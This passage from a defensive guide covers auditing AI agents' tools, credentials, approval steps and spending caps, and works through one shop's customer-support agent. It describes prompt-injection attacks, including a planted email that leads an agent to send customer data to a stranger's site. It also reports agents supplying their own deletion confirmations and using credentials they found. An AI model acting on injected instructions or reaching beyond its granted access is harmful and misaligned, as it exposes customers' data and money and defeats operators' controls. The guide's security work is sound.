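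Newer systems may resist injection much better. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in Claude Code's automatic mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that the mode could catch a harmful software package that a project's instructions present as a normal step. Even if the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 messages would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts also came from only 72 scenarios, which makes the estimate less precise.

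#### Weighted scores

Risk scores that add up points, like the one from mcp-sec-audit, make it easy to sort many tools, but a dangerous tool can still get a modest total. Huang and colleagues built a malicious tool to run commands, read and write files and use the network, and their scanner gave it 42.5 out of 100, which it labels "medium". The scanner rated 92.3% of the poisoned tool descriptions in MCPTox "low", with an average score of 9.96. A "low" rating doesn't correspond to any amount of money or probability.

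Adding points also treats a combination as the sum of its parts. Parkinson and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the amount that extra access takes from an agent's budget as its session approaches a forbidden combination. The multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one of the three Rule of Two properties and 3 when it has two. Their software refuses the third, however much budget is left. In their simulated attack, this refusal prevented the theft, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could hold and for how long.

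#### The Irreversibility Budget

*The Irreversibility Budget* falls between expected loss and the worst case. It charges each action a high percentile of the loss that would remain after recovery. In its simulation, a company recovers 75% of a mistaken order's value on average, but sometimes much less. A $50,000 order can then have three different figures:

| Measure | Figure for a $50,000 order |
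|---|---|
| Expected loss | $12,500 |
| 95th percentile, which the budget charges | $26,000 |
| Maximum | $50,000 |

In a simulation, each of 50 purchasing agents may spend up to $50,000 per order, and the company tolerates a total loss of $250,000. With limits only on each agent, the fleet exceeded that tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. A budget shared by all the agents kept every run within the tolerance, but it allowed only 14% of the orders in a sudden burst, and later orders had to wait for the budget to refill.

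These results depend on correct charges. When a shared event cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, the fleet went over the limit in 59% of runs, although the ledger showed no problem. Some evidence suggests that agents act together in this way. In records from AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, a single planted instruction led to the same external effect in an average of 84% of the runs that shared it.

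A percentile can also miss rare, large losses. If an action has a 4% chance of losing $400,000 and otherwise loses nothing, its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so it would use none of the budget. Two independent actions of this kind have a 7.8% chance of at least one loss, and the 95th percentile for the pair is $400,000. The paper acknowledges that percentiles can't simply be added, and mentions expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes, as an alternative. For an action like this, *D* is a more useful warning than the percentile.

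Expected loss is still the better measure for frequent, ordinary mistakes, because the operator can work out from its own logs how often they happen and what they cost. For rare or hostile events, the operator has little data for choosing a figure, and the simulation suggests that it is safer to choose one that is too high. Charging half the correct amount let the fleet exceed its limit in 32% of runs without any warning. Charging four times the correct amount blocked 95% of the proposed spending, but a purchasing department would notice that the same day.

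## What should follow from the findings, and when must the audit be repeated?

Once every tool has a mark and a damage figure, the operator can fill in the last column of the audit record, the decision. It is best to consider the remedies in this order:

1. Remove the tool.
2. Narrow the credential.
3. Replace a general-purpose tool with a specific one.
4. Cap amounts and rates at the service.
5. Make the effect undoable.
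6. Ask a person to approve each call.

Removing, narrowing or replacing a tool reduces the set of calls the agent can make, so a bad call outside that set fails regardless of why the model proposed it. A cap lets a bad call through but limits the loss. Undoing a change works only if somebody notices the problem in time. Approval comes last because it depends on a person paying attention to every call.

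Each remedy changes different columns of the record:

| Remedy | What changes in the record | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool | The row disappears, unless the agent has another way to do the same thing | The late-orders agent loses `run_sql` |
| Narrow the credential | Scope, and often principal, mark and maximum damage | The agent gets its own login, which can only read orders and correct addresses |
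| Replace a general tool | Tool and purpose, and usually mark and maximum damage | A tool that corrects one address replaces the general order editor |
| Cap amounts and rates | Limits in force; a cap on the amount also lowers maximum damage | Refunds stop at $200 each and $2,000 a day |
| Make the effect undoable | Mark, from irreversible to write, and maximum damage | Deleted orders stay recoverable for 30 days |
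| Require approval | Limits in force only | A manager confirms each parcel redirection |

Requiring approval does not change the mark or the maximum damage, because a person can approve the worst permitted call. It does reduce the exposure from repeated calls by slowing the agent down, but a rate cap does this more reliably. With only the $200 limit, the support agent could pay refunds all weekend. The daily cap limits the loss between Friday evening and Monday morning to $8,000, since that period includes parts of four calendar days.

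The list ranks the fixes by preference, but an operator can make them in a different order. Setting a cap may take ten minutes, while building a specific tool may take a week, so a sensible operator sets the cap today and replaces the existing tool later.

### How much does removing tools help?

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested tool removal on recorded AgentDojo runs, which included injected instructions meant to mislead GPT-4o. For each task, a language model selected the tools the task would need, using only the user's request and the list of available tools. A program then checked which recorded calls used a tool the model had not selected. On the 76 test tasks, attacks had succeeded in 45.7% of the original runs. Blocking the unselected tools would have cut that to 10.2%.

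The model sometimes left a needed tool off the list, so the list would also have blocked a call in 16.2% of ordinary tasks. Adding checks on arguments and call order lowered attack success to 3.3% but flagged at least one call in 40.4% of ordinary tasks. Removing tools therefore gave most of the protection while interrupting less than half as many ordinary tasks.

A replay can't show whether a blocked agent would have found another route. In complete runs with AgentDojo's own tool filter, which works in a similar way, 6.5% of attacks succeeded, and the agent finished 69.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% without the filter. But all these runs used a model from May 2024. The same attack failed in all 20 runs when Shavit tried it on GPT-5.2 with no defence, so the percentages probably don't apply to current models.

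### How often does anybody have to approve?

An operator who decides to require approval may assume that the software already asks for it. MCP's specification leaves this to the server or the host, and the developers of each may expect the other to do it. In November 2026, Yao and colleagues reported what servers and hosts do, based on their source code.

#### Servers

The servers were 1,000 GitHub projects from the official MCP registry: the 200 with the most stars and 800 chosen at random. A tool counted as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, which is close to what the audit marks as irreversible.

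A rule-based extractor flagged tools that looked destructive, and two language models from different companies read the code of 366 of them. The models agreed on whether a tool was destructive for 89% of them (a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A third model settled the disagreements, leaving 269 tools classified as destructive. Two people then checked a sample and agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. The models had called the other five destructive, but the people considered them reversible or harmless, so the study probably slightly overcounts destructive tools.

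Because the extractor had missed 83% of the destructive tools in the 40 projects for which the models listed every tool, Yao and colleagues added the missed ones to their sample before estimating these shares:

| What happens on the server before a destructive call | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| No confirmation and no destructive annotation | 70% |
| A destructive annotation, but no confirmation | 20% |
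| A confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| A question to the user, but the call proceeds if the host can't relay it | 0.2% |
| A refusal unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools therefore have no confirmation on the server (95% confidence interval 82–95%). The split between 70% and 20% is much less certain, because the correction for missed tools is based on only 40 projects.

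A confirmation that the model can supply is poor protection. In one test, a server refused to delete a note unless the call included `confirm=true`. Injected text that didn't mention this argument told the models to delete a note the user wanted to keep. The models tried in 169 runs, and in 127 of those they added the argument themselves and deleted the note.

#### Hosts

Of the 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits in the study, 32 have no approval step by default. These are all 16 development kits and 16 of the 25 finished applications. Of the other nine applications, seven ask for approval before ordinary calls, one decides from annotations, and one lets a language model decide.

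Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, nothing forces the agent to get a person's approval. The servers' own safeguards lowered this share by only about three percentage points, from the 64% of applications that have no approval step. Adding seven closed-source applications, which the researchers judged from documentation, lowers the share to 47.5%. These figures give every application equal weight, so they don't show what share of users or calls lack approval.

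If every host asked for approval before using any tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive, the share of pairs without approval would fall to 5.4%. But among tools that the extractor had flagged and the coders judged not destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. An operator who has already marked every tool in the audit can avoid many of these prompts by having the host follow those marks instead of the annotations.

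Majeed and colleagues found that 37.2% of the MCP applications they studied had an approval step that blocks calls. They counted any such step in the code, even if it was off by default. Another 20.0% had neither an approval step nor a way to restrict which tools were enabled, so the model could run anything the servers offered.

### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, cited by Parkinson and colleagues, reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. It doesn't give the number of users, the period covered, or an estimate of how many approved commands were safe. The figure doesn't prove carelessness, because careful users would also approve 93% of prompts if 93% of the commands were safe.

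Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later, more direct test of attention, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task while approving an agent's commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them.

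The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee with a live database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing the prompts with a classifier, a model that reviews each command. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It missed 17% in an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its user's wishes. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

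Users seem to review whole plans more carefully than individual prompts. Anthropic reports that they approve 97% of individual prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, although some of those rejections may reflect taste more than caution.

Many users also turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear (some had both problems). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

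More informative approval prompts can help people reject unsafe requests. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, 32.5% when they also saw a chronological log of the relevant facts, and 24.2% when a display organized the same facts around the consequences. The difference between the log and the consequence display could be due to chance, so most of the benefit seems to come from the facts themselves. Participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%. A prompt for a refund should therefore show at least the amount, the original charge, the customer's earlier refunds, and whether the shop can get the money back.

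### Why ask only about irreversible calls?

Suppose an agent makes 200 calls a day: 150 reads, 44 writes and 6 irreversible actions. If a manager approves only the irreversible actions rather than every call, they make six decisions a day instead of 200, which leaves time to look up the order before each one.

Exempting reads may reduce safety only slightly. In Shavit's replay of the tool lists, letting the agent use any tool that only read the user's own data left attack success at the harmful step unchanged at 9.6% and reduced the share of ordinary tasks with a blocked call from 16.2% to 8.8%. But in the version with every check switched on, also exempting web fetches raised attack success from 2.0% to 5.8%, which supports marking an unrestricted web fetch as irreversible.

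A thousand wrong writes can take days to undo, even if each one is reversible. Nobody will read a thousand approval prompts, but a rate cap would stop the agent much earlier. Some agents also make too many irreversible calls for a person to review. A shop that pays 300 small refunds a day could allow those under $50 automatically, up to a daily cap, and require approval for the rest.

The operator must also decide what happens when nobody answers. In Yao and colleagues' tests, Codex CLI refused the deletion when it ran without a user present. Refusing is the safer default, though an agent that works at night will leave some tasks unfinished until morning.

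### Allow-lists of servers and tools

An allow-list names the servers and tools that an agent may use, and software refuses everything else. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes one that Enclawed, Metere's company, built so that its agent could use Google's MCP server for Gmail. The list permits tools such as `search_threads` and `create_draft`. Before sending each call, the host checks that the tool's exact name is on the list for that server. If it isn't, the host refuses the call and records the refusal. The agent therefore couldn't use a deletion tool that Google added later, even if the server advertised it to the model.

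In Metere's test, a language model generated 27,025 different tool names intended to get past the check, and the software rejected all of them. An exact comparison of names ought to do that, so the test mainly rules out programming mistakes. Metere acknowledges that the list of allowed tools doesn't stop a server from misusing a tool on it. The list also can't restrict an agent that has a shell and can read the server's token.

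Allow-lists are more common than approval steps. Majeed and colleagues found a way to enable or disable servers or tools in 77.2% of applications, about twice the share with an approval step. However, a switch for whole servers is too coarse for most audits.

### Elastic least privilege, an untested proposal

A fixed allow-list suits an agent with one job. For general assistants, whose needs change with each task, Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege. It has five parts:

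- The *baseline* is the small amount of access that the agent always has.
- The *envelope* is the most that it may request, which its owner sets in advance.
- A *lease* is a temporary grant, lasting for example up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
- The *budget* pays for leases by the minute and refills over time.
- The *ceiling* is a set of operations and combinations that the agent may never have, whatever its budget.

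A program called the issuer hands out the credentials and charges for them at the rate

cost per minute = *s* × Σ (*h* × *w*),

where the sum covers all current leases. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* is the one described earlier, which rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination.

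In their example, an agent that has read strangers' comments has to repair a public project. Reading the code costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write permission gives the session a way to send data out, which raises the multiplier *s* from 1.5 to 3. Reading and writing together then cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 14 with the surcharge for a repeated request. The agent reads for six minutes, reads and writes for another six, and then gives up both leases. This uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units of its 600-unit budget. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240. The agent sees these prices before it chooses, so it has a reason to ask for less.

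The example is a short simulation with numbers that Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration. Nobody has shown that a model would respond to the prices, or that it would still finish its tasks if it did. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing four groups of agents: those that see no prices, those that are only instructed to prefer less access, those that see prices, and those that see prices and also have an enforced budget.

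The scheme also works only if the issuer controls every credential the agent can reach. PocketOS's agent found its token in an ordinary file, so using it would not have reduced any budget. In the meantime, operators can use temporary access without budgets. Microsoft recommends a minimal permanent role, with extra permissions that expire when the task ends.

### What should trigger a new audit?

An audit describes the agent as it was on one day. Five kinds of change call for a new one:

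| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Tool list | The mark and maximum damage of each new or altered tool |
| Credential | Principal, scope, and anything else the new credential opens |
| Model | The host's built-in tools, and every decision to accept a risk |
| Data source | Whether strangers can write to it, and whether it contains private data |
| Purpose | Whether the agent still needs each tool and permission |

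A new model doesn't change what a credential permits, so the maximum damage usually stays the same, but it can greatly change the chance of a bad call. In Yao and colleagues' injection tests, GPT-4o-mini deleted the wrong note in 215 of 240 runs, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never did so in 240 runs with the same tools. ToolPrivBench also found large differences between models in how often they chose more access than they needed. An operator who accepted a risk because the old model had behaved well therefore needs to review that decision.

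A new data source is easy to overlook because the tools and credentials may stay the same. If the shop started adding customers' emails to the late-orders agent's daily input, strangers could then give it instructions. An agent's purpose often changes gradually, as when this one went from reporting late orders to fixing them. Microsoft recommends requiring re-approval whenever an agent's workflow changes materially.

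After a small change, the auditor should repeat the search for indirect access and the check for dangerous combinations across the whole inventory, but doesn't have to redo every row.

An agent's risks can change even when nobody modifies the agent. The owner of a personal token may join a confidential project, or a cloud provider may raise its prices. A review on a fixed date, perhaps every quarter, would catch these changes. It is also a good time to practise disabling the agent's identity and undoing its changes, which Microsoft advises teams to test in advance.

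### Blocking new tools until somebody marks them

Software can watch for changes to the tool list. During the audit, the operator saves each tool's full definition, including its description, schema and annotations, and computes a fingerprint of it. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that changes if any character of the definition changes. A program between the host and the servers then compares every list it receives with the saved one:

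```
for tool in current_list:
    saved = inventory.find(tool.server, tool.name)
    if saved is missing:
        block(tool, "new: needs a mark")
    else if fingerprint(tool) != saved.fingerprint:
        block(tool, "changed: needs a new mark")
    else:
        allow(tool)
```

The program forwards only the allowed tools to the model and refuses calls to the others. It should put the fields of each definition in a fixed order before computing the fingerprint, or harmless reordering will cause false alarms. It also logs tools that have disappeared, since a job may depend on them.

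Comparing whole definitions also catches new operations added under an old name, like those GitHub added to `pull_request_review_write`. A changed description should trigger a block too, because it is passed to the model and could contain an injected instruction.

The comparison has to run every time the host receives a list, not only when it first connects. Metere describes an attack in which a server first shows a harmless definition, then changes it before the call. The comparison can't detect a server that changes its code but not the definition, as the unofficial Postmark server did, so the operator still needs fixed versions and narrow credentials.

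If every update produced a request to approve ten new tools, the person responsible would soon approve them without reading them. It is better to leave new tools blocked without asking anybody, and to mark one only when a task needs it. Changed tools that the agent already uses need prompt attention, because its work may stop until somebody marks them again.

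## What does a complete audit of one agent look like?

Suppose an online shop, larger than the one in the earlier examples, wants to put a prototype customer-support agent into service. The shop takes about 600 orders a day, averaging $80 each, and its customers pay by card. The agent reads each email sent to the support address, looks up the order, answers the customer, and refunds faulty or undelivered goods.

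### The prototype's eight tools

The first half of the audit record covers who answers for each tool, why the agent has it, and whose credential it uses:

| Tool | Owner | Purpose | Principal | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_orders` | Head of support | Find a customer's order | Service account `support-bot` | Read every order |
| `run_sql` | Lead developer | Answer questions that `search_orders` can't | Database administrator | Read, change or delete any table |
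| `issue_refund` | Head of payments | Refund faulty or undelivered goods | The shop's payment account | Everything in the payment account |
| `send_email` | Head of support | Answer customers | The support mailbox | Write to any address |
| `update_ticket` | Head of support | Record what happened | Service account `support-bot` | Edit any ticket and post replies that customers receive |
| `fetch_url` | Lead developer | Read couriers' tracking pages | None | Any address on the internet |
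| Code-hosting connector | Lead developer | Report faults in the website | The developer | Every repository she can open |
| Shell | Nobody | Debugging that ended in week three | Operating-system account `agent` | Every file and program open to that account |

The refund tool has the widest gap between purpose and scope. The developer gave its server the payment account's secret key, the kind most providers issue first. *Restricted API keys*, a page in Stripe's documentation, warns that any person, agent or system with such a key can create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts.

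### What the search for indirect access adds

The auditor's search for whatever these tools can open turns up four things:

- The refund server takes the payment key from an environment variable. The shell runs under the same account and can read it.
- A settings file contains the database administrator's password.
- The nightly backup script contains a storage key that can delete backups as well as add them.
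- The code-hosting connector can change the main branch of the website's repository, and a workflow publishes every such change.

The first item makes the limits on refunds ineffective. An agent that has read the key can send requests straight to the payment provider, which doesn't enforce the refund tool's $2,000 maximum. The agent could bypass any lower cap on the refund server in the same way. The tool's limits won't be effective until the shop removes the shell or replaces the key, and it should do both.

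The developer hadn't done anything unusual. Stripe's *API keys* recommends a secrets vault, but suggests environment variables where a vault isn't available. It also recommends access policies, which can restrict a key to the merchant's own servers. Such a policy would stop a thief who copied the key to another computer, but not this agent, because its shell runs on one of the permitted servers.

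People also store credentials without knowing what they permit. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS's founder wrote that he would never have stored his token if he had known it could delete production volumes.

### The marks before any changes

The second half of the record gives each tool's mark, with the reason for it. Class 2 means serious or lasting harm.

| Tool | Mark and reason | Maximum damage per call | Limits in force |
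|---|---|---|---|
| `search_orders` | Read: it changes nothing, and the results stay inside the system | None by itself | None |
| `run_sql` | Irreversible: it can delete tables, and the agent can also delete the backups | All order records, or one day's if a backup survives | None |
| `issue_refund` | Irreversible: the shop can't reliably recall a refund | $2,000 through the tool | $2,000 per refund; 60 calls a minute; no refund above the original charge |
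| `send_email` | Irreversible: the recipient keeps the message | Class 2: any customer data the agent has read | None |
| `update_ticket` | Irreversible: customers receive public replies at once | Class 2: the same data | A reply reaches only the ticket's customer |
| `fetch_url` | Irreversible: a web address can carry data to a stranger | Class 2: the same data | None |
| Code-hosting connector | Irreversible: it can publish private code or change the live website | Unbounded | None |
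| Shell | Irreversible: it can use every credential it finds | Unbounded, at least $150,000 | None |

The $2,000 limit comes from the tool's schema. The auditor lists it only after requesting a $2,001 refund in the provider's test environment and seeing the server reject it.

Some of these marks have counterparts in published work. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) rates an office assistant's tools to grade attacks on the assistant. It treats search tools as read-only and `send_email` as irreversible, and its severity rating for an email depends on whether the recipient is an outsider.

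### Refunds

One call can lose $2,000, not counting any fee for the refund. Suppose staff take 30 minutes to notice an alert about unusual refunds and stop the agent. At 60 calls a minute, the agent can make 1,800 calls in that time, and the losses would total $3.6 million. But the payment account holds only $150,000, so the exposure is limited to that amount.

The $3.6 million figure also assumes 1,800 charges of at least $2,000, which a shop with $80 orders won't have. But 1,800 refunds of $80 still come to $144,000, and the shop takes 1,800 orders in three days. A few large charges would mainly make the loss faster, since 75 refunds of $2,000 would empty the account in 75 seconds.

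Sixty calls a minute is also slow compared with what Stripe allows. Stripe's *Rate limits* gives a default of 25 requests a second for most individual operations. At that rate, 75 refunds take three seconds, so a person couldn't read an alert in time to stop them. Providers set these limits to keep their systems stable, so an auditor shouldn't expect them to protect a merchant's money.

Losses could exceed the $150,000 bound, too. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a card refund that exceeds the available balance stays pending until the balance can cover it. New sales could therefore fund the mistaken refunds, at up to $48,000 a day. In some regions Stripe may also debit the merchant's bank account to recover a negative balance. The auditor should record the $150,000 bound with the condition that staff can stop the pending refunds before new money arrives.

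Stripe sends refunds only to the original payment method, so an attacker who has bought nothing can't collect the money. This removes one motive for an attack, but the shop could still lose all the money and would have to ask hundreds of customers to pay it back.

#### The effect of a cap

The auditor proposes a cap of $100 per refund and 20 refunds a day, enforced outside the model. The agent can then refund at most 20 × $100 = $2,000 a day. It could do that in 20 seconds, so a faster alert would no longer save much money. The counter should cover the previous 24 hours. If it resets at midnight, the agent could pay out $2,000 just before and another $2,000 just after.

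A cap can also make wrongful refunds harder to notice. Twenty refunds a day may look like ordinary business, so the alert for unusual refunds might never go off. If somebody compares refunds with returned and missing parcels every week, losses can reach $14,000 between checks.

#### Do such caps exist?

The simplest place for the cap is the shop's own refund server, and a cap there works with any payment provider. A second cap at the provider is worth having in case somebody uses the key directly.

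A restricted key alone can't limit the amount of a refund, because Stripe only lets a merchant set the key's access to each resource to "none", "read" or "write". Stripe's *API permissions reference* also puts changing or cancelling a refund under the same permission as capturing a charge (collecting a payment that the customer's bank has on hold). So a key that can issue refunds can probably also collect held payments.

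Under Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, an administrator can create approval rules that block a refund, or hold it for a reviewer, if the amount or the number of requests in a given period exceeds a threshold. The rules can target team members and "agent-tagged" keys, restricted keys that the merchant has labelled as belonging to an AI agent. The documentation doesn't mention ordinary secret keys as a target, so the shop shouldn't assume that a rule would restrict its old key.

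Only one rule can be active for each kind of action, so the shop must either block every refund that breaks either limit or send all of those refunds to a reviewer. The auditor prefers blocking, because a reviewer could approve a $2,000 mistake. The shop also has to change Stripe's default rule, which covers refunds from agent-tagged keys, and check that the rule accepts a one-day period.

Other companies offer similar controls. *Configure account rules*, a help page from the payment company Checkout.com, describes an approval step for refunds above a chosen amount. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows a gateway, a program between agents and their tools, that limits a refund tool to "$500 or less". The example's policy tests for amounts *below* 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The error is harmless, but it is a good reason to test a cap at the limit as well as one dollar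 above it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes checks only on traffic through such a gateway, so a shell that sends the payment key straight to the provider would bypass them.

### The database

`run_sql` logs in as an administrator, so a single call can delete the orders table. The shop makes a backup every night. If the deletion comes just before the next backup, the shop loses the records of a full day's 600 orders, which average $80 each and total $48,000.

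That $48,000 is the value of the orders affected, and the shop's loss is a different figure. The customers have already paid, the goods are still in the warehouse or on the road, and the payment provider has its own record of every charge. An estimate of the loss might look like this:

| Part of the loss | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the backup | 2 engineers × 6 hours × $100 | $1,200 |
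| Rebuilding 540 orders from payment records and confirmation emails | 45 hours × $30 | $1,350 |
| Profit on 60 orders that nobody can rebuild | 60 × $20 | $1,200 |
| Extra cost to those customers of buying elsewhere | 60 × $5 | $300 |
| Total | | $4,050 |

The total depends mostly on how many orders staff can rebuild, so the shop should have them try rebuilding a sample before relying on the total.

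All of this assumes that the backup survives, and in the prototype it might not, because the shell can read the storage key in the backup script and use it to delete every copy. The auditor can't count the backup as protection yet, so the damage entry has to cover the shop's whole order history. The fix is to run backups from a separate machine, under an account that no credential on the agent's server can reach.

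The undo window in Railway's *Undoable deletes* (2026) wouldn't help here, because `run_sql` deletes tables, not storage volumes.

### Customer data, incoming email and outward requests

The prototype combines private data, text from strangers and several ways to send data out. An attack could go as follows:

1. A stranger emails the support address. The message asks about a late parcel and contains an instruction to look up recent orders and "confirm" them at a certain web address.
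2. The agent reads the message and follows the instruction.
3. `search_orders` returns other customers' names and addresses.
4. `fetch_url` opens the stranger's site, with those names and addresses in the URL.

Removing `fetch_url` would block only the last step of this version. The agent could still put the same data in an email, a public ticket reply, a public code repository or a shell command. Five of the eight tools can send data out, so it is easier to restrict what the agent can read than to block every tool that can send data out.

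The auditor proposes that the agent handle each ticket in a separate session with access to only one customer's orders. The server, not the model, determines which customer. Since a sender's address can be forged, replies should go to the address in the customer's account so that an impersonator doesn't receive them.

### The decisions and what the shop gives up

| Tool | Decision | Function given up |
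|---|---|---|
| `search_orders` | Narrow to the ticket's customer | Helping people who write from an unknown address |
| `run_sql` | Remove | Unusual questions, such as who bought a recalled kettle |
| `issue_refund` | Keep, with a new key and the cap | Automatic refunds above $100 |
| `send_email` | Narrow to the customer's registered address | Writing to couriers and suppliers |
| `update_ticket` | Narrow to internal notes and status | Public replies from the ticket system |
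| `fetch_url` | Replace with `get_tracking` | Opening customers' links, such as photos of damage |
| Code-hosting connector | Remove | Automatic fault reports to the developers |
| Shell | Remove | Debugging on the live server |

Staff take over the work the agent can no longer do. If eight refund requests a day exceed $100 and each takes five minutes, staff spend 40 minutes a day on them. Queries like the one for the recalled kettle are needed less often, and an analyst can run them. Customers will probably notice the loss of photos most, because a support agent that can't see the damage has to pass many complaints to a person.

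Removing the shell doesn't make the old secrets safe, since the agent may already have copied them into a log or a conversation. The shop has to replace the payment key, the database password, the storage key and the developer's token. Stripe can keep an old key working for up to seven days after its replacement, but the shop should choose immediate expiry and accept a short interruption to refunds.

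After these changes, five tools remain:

| Tool | Credential | Mark and reason | Maximum damage per call | Limits in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_orders` | New login that can only read orders | Read: it changes nothing, and the results stay inside the system | None by itself | The database returns only the ticket's customer's orders |
| `issue_refund` | Agent-tagged payment key | Irreversible: the shop still can't reliably recall a refund | $100 | $100 per refund and 20 a day, at both the server and the provider |
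| `send_email` | Mail account that can only send | Irreversible: the customer keeps the message | Class 1: a wrong or confusing answer | The server fills in the recipient |
| `update_ticket` | Ticket account without public replies | Write: staff check tickets daily and can restore any version from the past 90 days | $10 of staff time | The agent can't edit the ticket history |
| `get_tracking` | Courier key that can only read | Read: the courier already holds the parcel's record | None by itself | The server returns only fixed status codes |

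The PostgreSQL database can enforce the limit on `search_orders` with row-level security, which hides rows from a login according to a rule. Administrators bypass these rules, so the tool needs its own login without administrator rights. Before filling in the last column, the auditor tries a $101 refund, a 21st refund, another customer's order number and a public ticket reply, and confirms that each fails.

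### Where two auditors could disagree

Irreversible is the safer mark for the refund tool, because a bad refund takes 30 minutes to detect and may not be cancellable. Stripe lets staff cancel some card refunds by hand in its web dashboard, but only for a short time. An auditor at a shop where somebody watches every refund might mark the tool as a write instead.

**The ticket tool.** If closing a ticket automatically sends the customer a message, `update_ticket` has an effect outside the shop, and a strict auditor would mark it irreversible. People often classify small changes like this differently. For example, the models used by Yao and colleagues classified renaming a project as destructive, but the human reviewers disagreed.

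Both read marks assume that certain outside companies count as part of the system. That is easy to accept for the courier, which receives tracking numbers, but harder for the company that runs the language model, which receives every order the agent looks up. An auditor who counts that company as an outsider can't mark `search_orders` as a read.

The table puts a wrong email in class 1 and gives no dollar amount. But if the agent promises a customer $500 in compensation in an email, the shop may decide to pay, and in some places may have to. A second auditor could reasonably ask for a lawyer's estimate.

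Such differences seem to be normal when people label tools. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), an independent rater sorted 150 tools into read, write and administer, and agreed with the study's own labels on 82% of them. Of the 27 disagreements, 20 were between write and administer.

Agreement between auditors can also be misleading. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people labelled 538 tools by the kind of action each performed, using only names, descriptions and schemas. They agreed closely (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two auditors who labelled the prototype's `update_ticket` from the same information might both have marked it a write and missed the replies that go to customers.

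The disagreement with the largest practical effect is over whether the finished agent needs supervision. It still reads strangers' emails, sees private data and can send messages and money, so it has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two and needs supervision under that rule. One auditor could accept the agent without supervision, because the data can go only to the customer it belongs to and refunds are capped at $2,000 a day. Another could insist that a person approve every refund. With at most 20 refunds a day, that would take somebody perhaps 40 minutes a day, which seems reasonable for the first few months, while the shop learns how often the agent is wrong.
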